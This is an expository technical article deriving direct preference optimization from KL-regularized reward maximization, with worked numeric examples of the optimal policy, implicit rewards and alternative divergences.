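# How direct preference optimization is derived from KL-regularized reward maximization

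## What the derivation starts from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more laborious procedure that developers had used to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The derivation is a short piece of algebra that starts from a particular way of looking at a language model, a measure of how far training has moved that model, and the objective that RLHF maximizes.

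### Policies, the reference model and KL divergence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y:

π(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

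A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Researchers call the function π a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the entire response. Computing π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x, takes a single pass through the network, which yields all the token probabilities. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2^170 different sequences of ten tokens, about 10^51.

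In a toy example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model can give only two responses: A, a lecture full of technical terms, and B, a plain two-sentence answer. Before any preference training, the model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

Both RLHF and DPO keep a fixed copy of the model from before preference training. This is the reference model, π_ref, and both methods penalize the trained policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average over the trained policy's own responses:

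KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The symbol E_{y∼π} means "draw responses y from π and take the average", and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose training moves the toy model from 0.8 and 0.2 to an even split. Response A then has a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470, and B has log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. Each comes up half the time, so the divergence is 0.223. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the direction, since averaging over the reference model's responses instead, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.193. In the direction that RLHF uses, the divergence is large when the policy favors responses that the reference model rarely gives. For a policy that always answered B, it would be log 5, or 1.609, and it would be infinite if the reference model gave B no probability at all.

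### The comparisons

A preference dataset is a list of triples (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with w for winner and l for loser. The triples don't include scores or record how much better the chosen response was. Rafailov and colleagues describe a setup in which the fine-tuned model writes both responses and human labelers pick one. Their dialogue experiments departed from this setup because the public dataset they used contained responses from an unknown model. They made a substitute reference model by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen responses.

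Today preference labels often come from models or fixed rules instead of people. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built 200,000 pairs for the reasoning models in *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the chosen response from a strong model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a weak model (Qwen 3 0.6B), without comparing the two texts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the chat version of the same family used 125,000 pairs made this way and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models. DPO's algebra holds however the labels are produced, but it treats each label as a random draw from an underlying preference probability. A rule that always prefers the larger model's response fits that description badly.

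### Two-stage RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good responses to a range of prompts. The two stages that follow start from this SFT model, which usually also serves as the reference model.

In stage one, developers fit an explicit reward model: a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top to produce the number. For each triple in the dataset the loss is

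−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the two responses get equal rewards the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.127 when it trails by 2. This is ordinary binary classification, the question being which of two responses the annotator chose, and σ of the reward difference is the predicted probability that the choice fell on y_w. (That reading of the reward is the Bradley-Terry model of choice.)

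Suppose annotators of the toy prompt choose the plain answer B over the lecture A four times in five. Write d for the reward of B minus the reward of A. The average loss is then

−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.8, which means d = log 4, about 1.386. The disagreement among annotators is what pins the gap down. Had every one of them chosen B, the loss would go on falling as d grew, and no finite gap would be the best one. The loss also leaves the zero point of the reward open, since adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. Developers commonly settle this by shifting rewards so that they average to zero; for the toy case it is simpler to give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.386.

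Stage two trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from the reference model. For each prompt it maximizes

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

and the full objective averages this over prompts. The number β sets the price of departure: the larger it is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model. In their own sentiment experiments Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. They give two reasons for having the penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy free to roam may settle on a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. With β = 1, the toy case comes out as follows.

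| Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference) | 0.277 | 0 | 0.277 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.470 |
| 0.8 | 1.109 | 0.832 | 0.277 |
| 1.0 | 1.386 | 1.609 | −0.223 |

Of the four policies, the one that always gives the better answer, B, earns the most reward but has the lowest total after the KL penalty is subtracted. The even split has the highest total, even though annotators prefer B by four to one.

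With two responses one can simply try the values. With 10^51 of them, developers have to estimate from samples, and here the cost comes in. A sampled token is a discrete choice, so no derivative passes through it. The average reward does have a gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, though, and a standard identity writes that gradient as an average over the policy's own responses:

E_{y∼π}[ ( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

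In practice, the training program samples a batch of responses from the current policy, scores each one by its reward minus its share of the KL penalty, and raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score. Every update changes the policy, so the program soon needs new responses, which the model must generate token by token. The gradient estimate is also noisy. If all scores are around 10, the update pushes up every sampled response, good or bad, and the difference between them shows only over many samples. The program therefore subtracts from each score a baseline, which is an estimate of the typical score.

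Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this stage in early RLHF work, limits how far one update can move the policy and gets its baseline from an additional network, the critic. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, single out the critic's extra computation and memory as a drawback. A PPO run involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) don't use a critic, but they still have to generate text throughout training.

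Ettinger and colleagues give a rough idea of how long that generation takes. For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. Their reinforcement learning relied largely on answers that a program can check, and the model wrote long chains of reasoning, so the gap reflects generating text inside the training loop more than RLHF as such.

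### The claim of 2023 and its uptake

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that the RLHF objective "can be optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective", the kind of classification loss that stage one already uses. Developers would keep that loss but replace the reward network's output with a quantity computed from the policy and the reference model, so they would need no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The optimization is exact only under certain conditions, including a policy that can represent any distribution and enough comparisons to determine the answer. The method can save memory even when those conditions aren't met. Because the dataset is fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and keep only the policy in memory. According to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF,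 this halves peak memory.

DPO is now a standard part of post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained model into a usable one. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as the three usual components of a modern recipe. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models trained with DPO, names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as earlier open-weight models that used it. Its place in the training sequence varies. Ettinger and colleagues put it between SFT and reinforcement learning. In the reasoning models of *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, it comes last, as a final adjustment to conversational behavior. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, on a Swiss family of fully open models, also apply it after reinforcement learning. They report that this stage raised the average over their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller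 model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. *Ministral 3*, *Apertus 1.5* and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) all use online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a reward model or a judge model ranks them. Online DPO keeps the loss of the 2023 method but brings back the sampling and scoring which that method had removed. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning from preferences still performs slightly better, but he advises most practitioners to start with DPO or one of its relatives because they are much simpler to run. There is little public evidence either way for closed frontier models.

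The derivation starts by finding a formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. It then rearranges that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model. Substituting this expression into the model of choice behind the stage-one loss gives a new loss, which is minimized over the policy's own parameters, with the recorded comparisons as data.

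## The optimal policy under a KL penalty

In the two-response example, the even split beats not only the other three policies in the table but every other policy there is. When the policy may be any distribution over responses, the objective has exactly one maximizer, the optimal policy π*, and a formula gives it directly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

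Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing these products by their sum over all responses, the partition function Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-response example with β = 1, the factor is 1 for A and 4 for B. Both products are 0.8, so A and B are equally likely. Z is 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.470, the total in the table for that policy.

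The remaining steps of the derivation need a slightly more complex example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, log 2 and log 4. Let β be 0.5, so that dividing by β doubles every reward.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.693 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.245 |
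| C | 0.2 | 1.386 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.653 |

The products sum to Z = 4.9. Response C goes from least likely under the reference model to most likely under π*. Its odds relative to A rise from 0.4 to 6.4, a factor of 16 that depends only on the two rewards and β. Under π* the expected reward is 1.075 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.561, so the penalized reward is 1.075 − 0.5 × 0.561, or 0.795. Two proofs show that no policy can achieve a higher value.

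### Rewriting the objective

Write J(π) for the objective on one prompt. The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under a single average:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, where it becomes exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β · E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

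By the definition of π*, the denominator equals Z(x) · π*(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the average as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The divergence in this last line is measured from π*, whereas the one in the penalty is measured from π_ref. The policy now appears only in the second term, so maximizing J means bringing that divergence as low as it will go. Gibbs' inequality puts the floor at zero. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging over π gives

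−KL(π‖π*) = E_{y∼π}[ log(π*/π) ] ≤ E_{y∼π}[ π*/π ] − 1 ≤ 0

and equality holds only if the two distributions agree on every response. J(π) therefore never exceeds β log Z(x), and it reaches that value only at π = π*. In the three-response example β log Z is 0.5 × log 4.9, or 0.795, which matches the total computed from the reward and the KL.

The identity also gives the exact cost of missing the optimum, which is β times the divergence from π*.

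| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | Total | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 | 0.619 |
| One third each | 0.693 | 0.070 | 0.658 | 0.273 |
| π* | 1.075 | 0.561 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Always C | 1.386 | 1.609 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

In every row, the total is 0.795 minus half the last column.

Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula this way in an appendix. In the conference proceedings, the last line of algebra before the conclusion has + Z(x) where it should have −log Z(x). The current preprint has the correct term. Neither term depends on π, so the error doesn't change the optimal policy, but using the printed line to compute the maximum in the example would give −2.45 instead of 0.795. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, derive the same identity and build a training method on it, since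 it turns reward maximization into matching one distribution to another. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of a single response.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The other proof treats the probabilities as separate unknowns, one for each response, and finds where the derivatives vanish. The prompt stays fixed, so x can drop out of the notation. A multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

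L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ( 1 − Σ_y π(y) )

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) · exp( −1 − λ/β )

The last factor is the same for all responses, so it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. The probabilities are positive without a further constraint. The objective's second derivative with respect to π(y) is −β/π(y), which is always negative, so this stationary point is the only maximum.

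The derivative condition means that, at the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. In the example it is 0 + 0.795 for A, 0.693 + 0.101 for B and 1.386 − 0.592 for C, all 0.795 up to rounding. If it were higher for one response than for the others, moving a little probability toward that response would raise the objective. The objective is the average of this quantity under the policy, so its maximum is the common value, which again gives β log Z. The policy gradient in the previous section uses the same quantity as the score for each sampled response. Once the policy reaches π*, subtracting a baseline of β log Z leaves every sample with a score of exactly zero, so the updates stop.

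### What β controls

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Holding the example's rewards fixed and varying β gives the following optimal policies.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.311 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.006 | 0.515 |
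| 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.803 | 0.161 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 1.075 | 0.561 | 0.795 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.385 | 1.598 | 1.225 |

As β tends to infinity, every factor exp(r/β) tends to 1, so π* approaches the reference model and the maximum value tends to the reference model's expected reward, 0.485. As β tends to zero, the term for the highest-reward response dominates the sum, so π* concentrates on that response and the maximum value tends to its reward, 1.386. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. At β = 0, the formula is undefined, and any split among the tied responses is optimal.

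Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the outcome at β = 0 "distribution collapse". They stress that even a perfect reward and perfect exploration would leave a model that gives one answer, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers expected reward. They concede that one might want only the single best output for translation or summarization, but reply that the full distribution represents the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

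The optimal policies for different β all lie on one curve. For example, taking the geometric mean of each response's probability under the reference model and under π* at β = 0.5, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives π* at β = 1. Ji and colleagues use this property to split β into two factors. One sets the weights in a geometric blend of the policy and the reference model, and the other is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes this new objective is still the original π*.

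The curve may also help explain a finding that Korbak and colleagues leave as an open puzzle. In RLHF experiments of 2022, Bai and colleagues found that expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula implies this relation close to the reference model, where the gain in reward is approximately √(2 · V · KL) and V is the variance of the reward under π_ref. In the example, V is 0.293. The approximation gives a gain of 0.307 at β = 1, where the true gain is 0.317, and 0.573 at β = 0.5, where the true gain is 0.590. This is at most a partial explanation, because the formula holds for optimal policies and a half-trained policy need not be optimal for any β.

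### A hard limit on the divergence

A developer can also limit the divergence instead of penalizing it, by maximizing expected reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. The solutions come from the same family. Let π* be the optimal policy for some β, and set ε = KL(π*‖π_ref). Any policy within the limit has a penalty of at most βε, which is the penalty for π*. If it earned more reward than π*, its reward minus penalty would also be higher, which is impossible by the first proof. So π* also solves the constrained problem, and β is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

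Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, worked from this side. Their method chooses a new policy for an agent by maximizing reward while bounding the divergence from the behavior already observed, and their multiplier η stands exactly where β stands here. The developer picks ε, so the algorithm has to find η. *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020), a robotics paper, gives the recipe for the case of a single decision: minimize, over η,

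ηε + η log( average of exp(R/η) )

where R is the reward and the average runs over samples from the old distribution. For the three responses with ε = 0.561, this expression is 1.203 at η = 1, 1.075 at η = 0.5 and 1.149 at η = 0.25. The minimum lies at η = 0.5, and its value is the expected reward of π*. For ε above log 5, or 1.609, the limit no longer binds, because even a policy that always answers C satisfies it.

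With many prompts, a developer can limit the KL divergence on each prompt or on average. Separate limits require a multiplier for each prompt, while a limit on the average requires only one, as in the derivation in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) for the states of a control problem. RLHF's single β therefore corresponds to a limit on the average, so the policy can end up far from the reference on some prompts and close to it on others. In their sentiment experiments, Rafailov and colleagues controlled PPO with target divergences from 3 to 12 and DPO with β.

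### What the formula takes for granted

Both proofs allow the policy to be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. The second proof uses this freedom explicitly when it varies each probability separately. In a real network, shared parameters mean that changing the probability of one response changes others, so the network may be unable to represent π*.

If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward. In lecture slides on a related control problem, Todorov (2014) similarly requires the controller to give zero probability to any transition that never happens without control. The output layer of a language model assigns every token some positive probability, so exact zeros don't arise, but very small probabilities have much the same effect, because a response that the reference model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common. If the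 example also included a response D with reference probability one in a million and reward log 16, twice the reward of C, D's share of π* would be about 0.00005. D would need a reward of 7.7 to take half the probability.

Z(x) must be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper bound or responses have a maximum length. If neither condition holds, Z(x) can be infinite. Suppose the reference model produces a response of n tokens with probability 2^(−n) and the reward is c per token. At β = 0.5, Z is infinite once c reaches 0.347, and the objective has no maximum because a policy can always increase it by producing longer responses. Even when Z(x) is finite, it sums over too many responses to compute directly.

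The reward scores the complete response, and the derivation treats that response as one action. It does not show how π* should choose the next token partway through. The formula comes from control problems that do have intermediate steps, and their solutions contain an extra term that accounts for later steps.

### Sources of the formula before DPO

The formula came to language models from control theory. Todorov's 2006 conference paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* studied a system that moves randomly between states when left alone. A controller can change the probabilities of these moves, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. This cost makes the minimization convex and gives the optimal control in closed form once the optimal value function, which measures the future cost from each state, is known. An exponential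 transformation makes the equation for that function linear. The uncontrolled system corresponds to the reference model, and the exponentiated future cost corresponds to exp(r/β).

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, recast Todorov's problems as the minimization of a single KL divergence, the same step the first proof takes. Computing the best control then becomes a problem of probabilistic inference, which can be solved approximately when the exact sum is intractable. They demonstrated this on block stacking and a cooperative game. The idea that control is a kind of inference is older. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces it to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced the reward with a random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation.

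Peters and colleagues reached the exponential form a year after Kappen's group, using the Lagrangian of the hard limit. Their version includes states, so the exponent is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. For a single decision with no next state, it reduces to the formula for π*. Their experiment with a simulated table-tennis robot, which had to choose among prepared strokes, illustrates how much the starting distribution can matter. When the starting policy succeeded about 24% of the time, learning could stall at around 39%, while a better starting policy allowed up to 59%. This isn't a direct test of the support condition, because the bound on information loss applies at each update and the starting policy is soon replaced. But an exponential reweighting can only raise the probability of behavior that already occurs.

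Human feedback was used in robotics before it was used in language models. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) used the same closed form, with a baseline that depends on the context. It then fitted the policy's parameters to samples, weighting each sample by the probability the formula gave it. This is one way to get a trained model from π*, which only specifies target probabilities.

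In work on language models, Korbak and colleagues trace the penalized objective to 2017 work by Jaques and others, who called it conservative fine-tuning, and to a 2019 dialogue paper that called it KL control. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 RLHF paper used the same objective with a reward model learned from human comparisons. Korbak and colleagues later gave the closed form for language models and explained it as Bayesian inference, drawing on Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

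In the running example, we can sample from π* by filtering draws from the reference model. Subtracting the highest reward, 1.386, from all three rewards leaves π* unchanged, because it scales every product and Z by the same factor. The factors exp(r/β) become 1/16, 1/4 and 1, which can serve as acceptance probabilities. We draw a response from the reference model, keep it with its acceptance probability, and otherwise draw again. About 31% of draws are accepted, and the accepted responses follow π* exactly, with about 10% A, 24% B and 65% C. This is rejection sampling, which Korbak and colleagues list among the ways to reach the target without training the model. Its weakness is a very low acceptance rate when good responses are rare.

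Korbak et al. (2022) show that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from a target distribution, and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximization without the KL term leads to a degenerate policy, whereas methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The equivalence can't settle which frame is right, since it makes the two descriptions of the penalized objective exactly equal. Their more practical point is that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, and either can go wrong without the other.

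## Writing the reward as a log-ratio against the reference model

The formula for π* turns a reward into a policy. DPO uses it in the opposite direction, starting from a policy and working out which reward would make that policy optimal. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

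This is exact for every response to which the reference model gives positive probability. Computing a response's log-ratio takes one pass through each network. Computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, but its value depends only on the prompt, so β log Z(x) shifts the reward of every response to x by the same amount. In the three-response example, with β = 0.5 and Z = 4.9, the two terms are as follows.

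| Response | Reward | β log(π*/π_ref) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.795 | 0.795 |
| B | 0.693 | −0.101 | 0.795 |
| C | 1.386 | 0.592 | 0.795 |

The log-ratios, multiplied by β, keep the gaps between the rewards, which are 0.693 from A to B and again from B to C. A response gains probability when its log-ratio is positive, which happens exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. B's reward is below β log Z, so its probability drops from 0.3 to 0.245. It drops even though B's reward is above the reference model's average of 0.485, because C gains so much probability.

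For a language model nobody can compute the shift exactly. Rafailov and colleagues therefore prove that a reward without it does the same work.

### Rewards that differ by a prompt-only shift

Under Definition 1 of the DPO paper, two rewards r and r′ are equivalent if r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. The rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386 are equivalent to 10, 10.693 and 11.386, and also to the log-ratios −0.795, −0.101 and 0.592. The shift f(x) can differ between prompts.

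By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so f(x) cancels. All three sets of rewards above give C an 80% chance of beating A, and B a 67% chance. The probabilities of rankings of several responses are also unchanged, because f(x) multiplies every term by the same factor.

By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every product π_ref · exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, as in the rejection sampling example. The result also follows without the formula, because the shift adds f(x) to every policy's objective and so cannot change which policy is best.

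Both lemmas also hold in reverse. If two rewards give the same Bradley-Terry probability for every pair, all their gaps are equal because σ is strictly increasing, so the rewards differ by a prompt-only shift. If two rewards have the same optimal policy for the same β and π_ref, they have the same log-ratios, so they can differ only in the prompt-only term β log Z. Unlimited comparisons would therefore determine a reward's equivalence class, which is exactly what the optimal policy depends on.

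### One reward from every class

Theorem 1 in the DPO paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. By the inversion, subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives β log(π*/π_ref), which is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Restricting rewards to log-ratios therefore does not reduce the range of preferences they can represent.

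The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response some probability, which Rafailov and colleagues call mild assumptions. The proof also needs Z(x) to be finite. In the earlier case, the reference model writes n tokens with probability 2^(−n). If the reward is 0.4 per token and β = 0.5, the Bradley-Terry preferences are well defined, and longer responses tend to win. But Z is infinite, so no policy has log-ratios that reproduce those preferences.

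Proposition 1 adds that each class contains only one such reward. For any policy π, the reward β log(π/π_ref) satisfies

E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

because exp(r/β) is just π/π_ref, and π_ref cancels. Now shift this reward by f(x). The average becomes exp(f(x)/β), which equals 1 only if f(x) = 0. Hence no other member of the class is a log-ratio. In the example, the average of exp(r/β) is 4.9 for the original rewards. Subtracting 0.795 divides it by 4.9, and the three terms of the new average are 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653, the probabilities under π*.

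This choice sets the reward's zero point differently from the usual convention, which makes the reward average zero over the dataset. The chosen representative averages −0.309 under the reference model and 0.281 under π*. The second average is exactly the KL penalty of π*, so the penalized total of π* is zero and every other policy's total is negative.

Rafailov and colleagues see a practical benefit in this, because the normalizing term acts as a baseline in the policy gradient. Earlier work subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which they interpret as a single-sample estimate of that term. They argue that the log-ratio reward needs no baseline. This is strictly true only at the optimum, where every response scores zero after the penalty. In the example, a policy that starts from the reference model has an average score of −0.309, so a baseline would still reduce the noise in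 its gradient estimate.

### What "secretly a reward model" means

The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reward in question is the implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and one can write it down for any policy, trained or not. Put r̂ into the formula for the optimal policy, and π_ref · exp(r̂/β) gives back π, which already sums to one. Every policy that gives each response some probability is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward.

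Even a bad policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Suppose a policy answers A with probability 0.9, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01. Its implicit rewards are 0.294, −0.602 and −1.498, and it maximizes that reward minus the KL penalty. But these rewards predict that C beats A one time in seven, whereas the example's true rewards predict four times in five. The reference model is also optimal for its own implicit reward, which is zero for every response and so predicts that either response in a pair is equally likely to win. Any reason to expect an implicit reward to match human judgment has to come from fitting the policy to comparisons, and experiments are needed to show how accurately the rewards of trained models predict new comparisons.

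A language model defines a reward only together with a particular β and reference model. Computing the implicit reward of π* with β = 1 instead of 0.5 doubles the gap between C and A, which raises the predicted chance that C wins from 80% to 94%. Keeping β = 0.5 but using a uniform reference model lowers the chance from 80% to 72%.

The implicit reward also can't compare responses to different prompts. If annotators are indifferent between all the responses to a prompt, the fitted implicit reward is zero for every response, whether the responses are all excellent or all useless. An explicit reward model fitted to comparisons has the same limitation, because adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the stage-one loss.

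Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, runs into the same ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal when the penalty is on low entropy, which amounts to KL with a uniform reference. In a state s, the reward of action a must have the form

λ log π*(a|s) + f(s) − γPf(s, a)

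where λ plays the part of β and γPf is the discounted average of f in the next state. With no next state, the last term vanishes and DPO's equivalence class remains, with the state in place of the prompt. The paper then picks its representative by least squares, where DPO picks the one whose exponentials average to 1. In tasks with several steps the extra term changes which rewards count as equivalent.

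A policy that gives some answers zero probability carries less information about the reward. If it always answers C, its implicit reward is 0.805 for C and minus infinity for both A and B, so the gap between A and B is undefined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the corresponding point that when experts always take the best action, their behavior shows which action is best but not how the others compare.

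### Other measures of departure

The logarithm in the implicit reward comes from the logarithm in the KL penalty. Replacing the penalty changes the formula, and the family of f-divergences shows how. An f-divergence uses a convex function that is zero at 1. Call it φ, because f(x) already stands for the shift. The divergence is the reference model's average of φ at the probability ratio:

D_φ(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

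With φ(u) = u log u, the divergence is KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL used as the penalty in RLHF. With φ(u) = −log u, it is KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived the reward for the whole family with Lagrange multipliers, as in the second proof for KL. They maximize expected reward minus β · D_φ. Besides the multiplier for the sum of the probabilities, now written λ(x), they need a multiplier α(y) ≥ 0 for the condition that each probability is not negative. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

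r(x, y) − β φ′( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − λ(x) + α(y) = 0

The multiplier α(y) would be a nuisance, because it depends on the response. But it can be nonzero only where π*(y|x) is zero, and for many divergences that never happens. If φ′(u) goes to minus infinity as u goes to zero, moving a sliver of probability onto an unused response costs less than it gains, whatever that response's reward. Then α(y) = 0 throughout, and

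r(x, y) = β φ′( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x)

λ(x) takes the place of β log Z(x). For reverse KL, φ′(u) is log u + 1, so λ(x) equals β log Z(x) − β and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For most other divergences, λ(x) has no closed form and one has to find it numerically. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that λ(x) is unique, because raising λ lowers every response's probability and so only one value makes the probabilities sum to one. The paper also shows that Lemma 2 carries over. If all the rewards rise by f(x), λ(x) rises by f(x) and the policy does not change.

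With the example's rewards and β = 0.5, four divergences give four different policies.

| Penalty | φ′(u) | Reward, up to a prompt-only shift | π* for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | β log(π/π_ref) | 0.102, 0.245, 0.653 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −β π_ref/π | 0.163, 0.178, 0.660 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | β log(2π/(π + π_ref)) | 0.027, 0.077, 0.896 |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 2β π/π_ref, if π > 0 | 0.257, 0.362, 0.380 |

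For the forward KL policy, −β π_ref/π is −1.538 for A, −0.845 for B and −0.152 for C, so B and C are again 0.693 and 1.386 above A. Using the log-ratio for the same policy would give gaps of 0.300 and 1.159, and the predicted chance that B beats A would be 57% instead of the true 67%.

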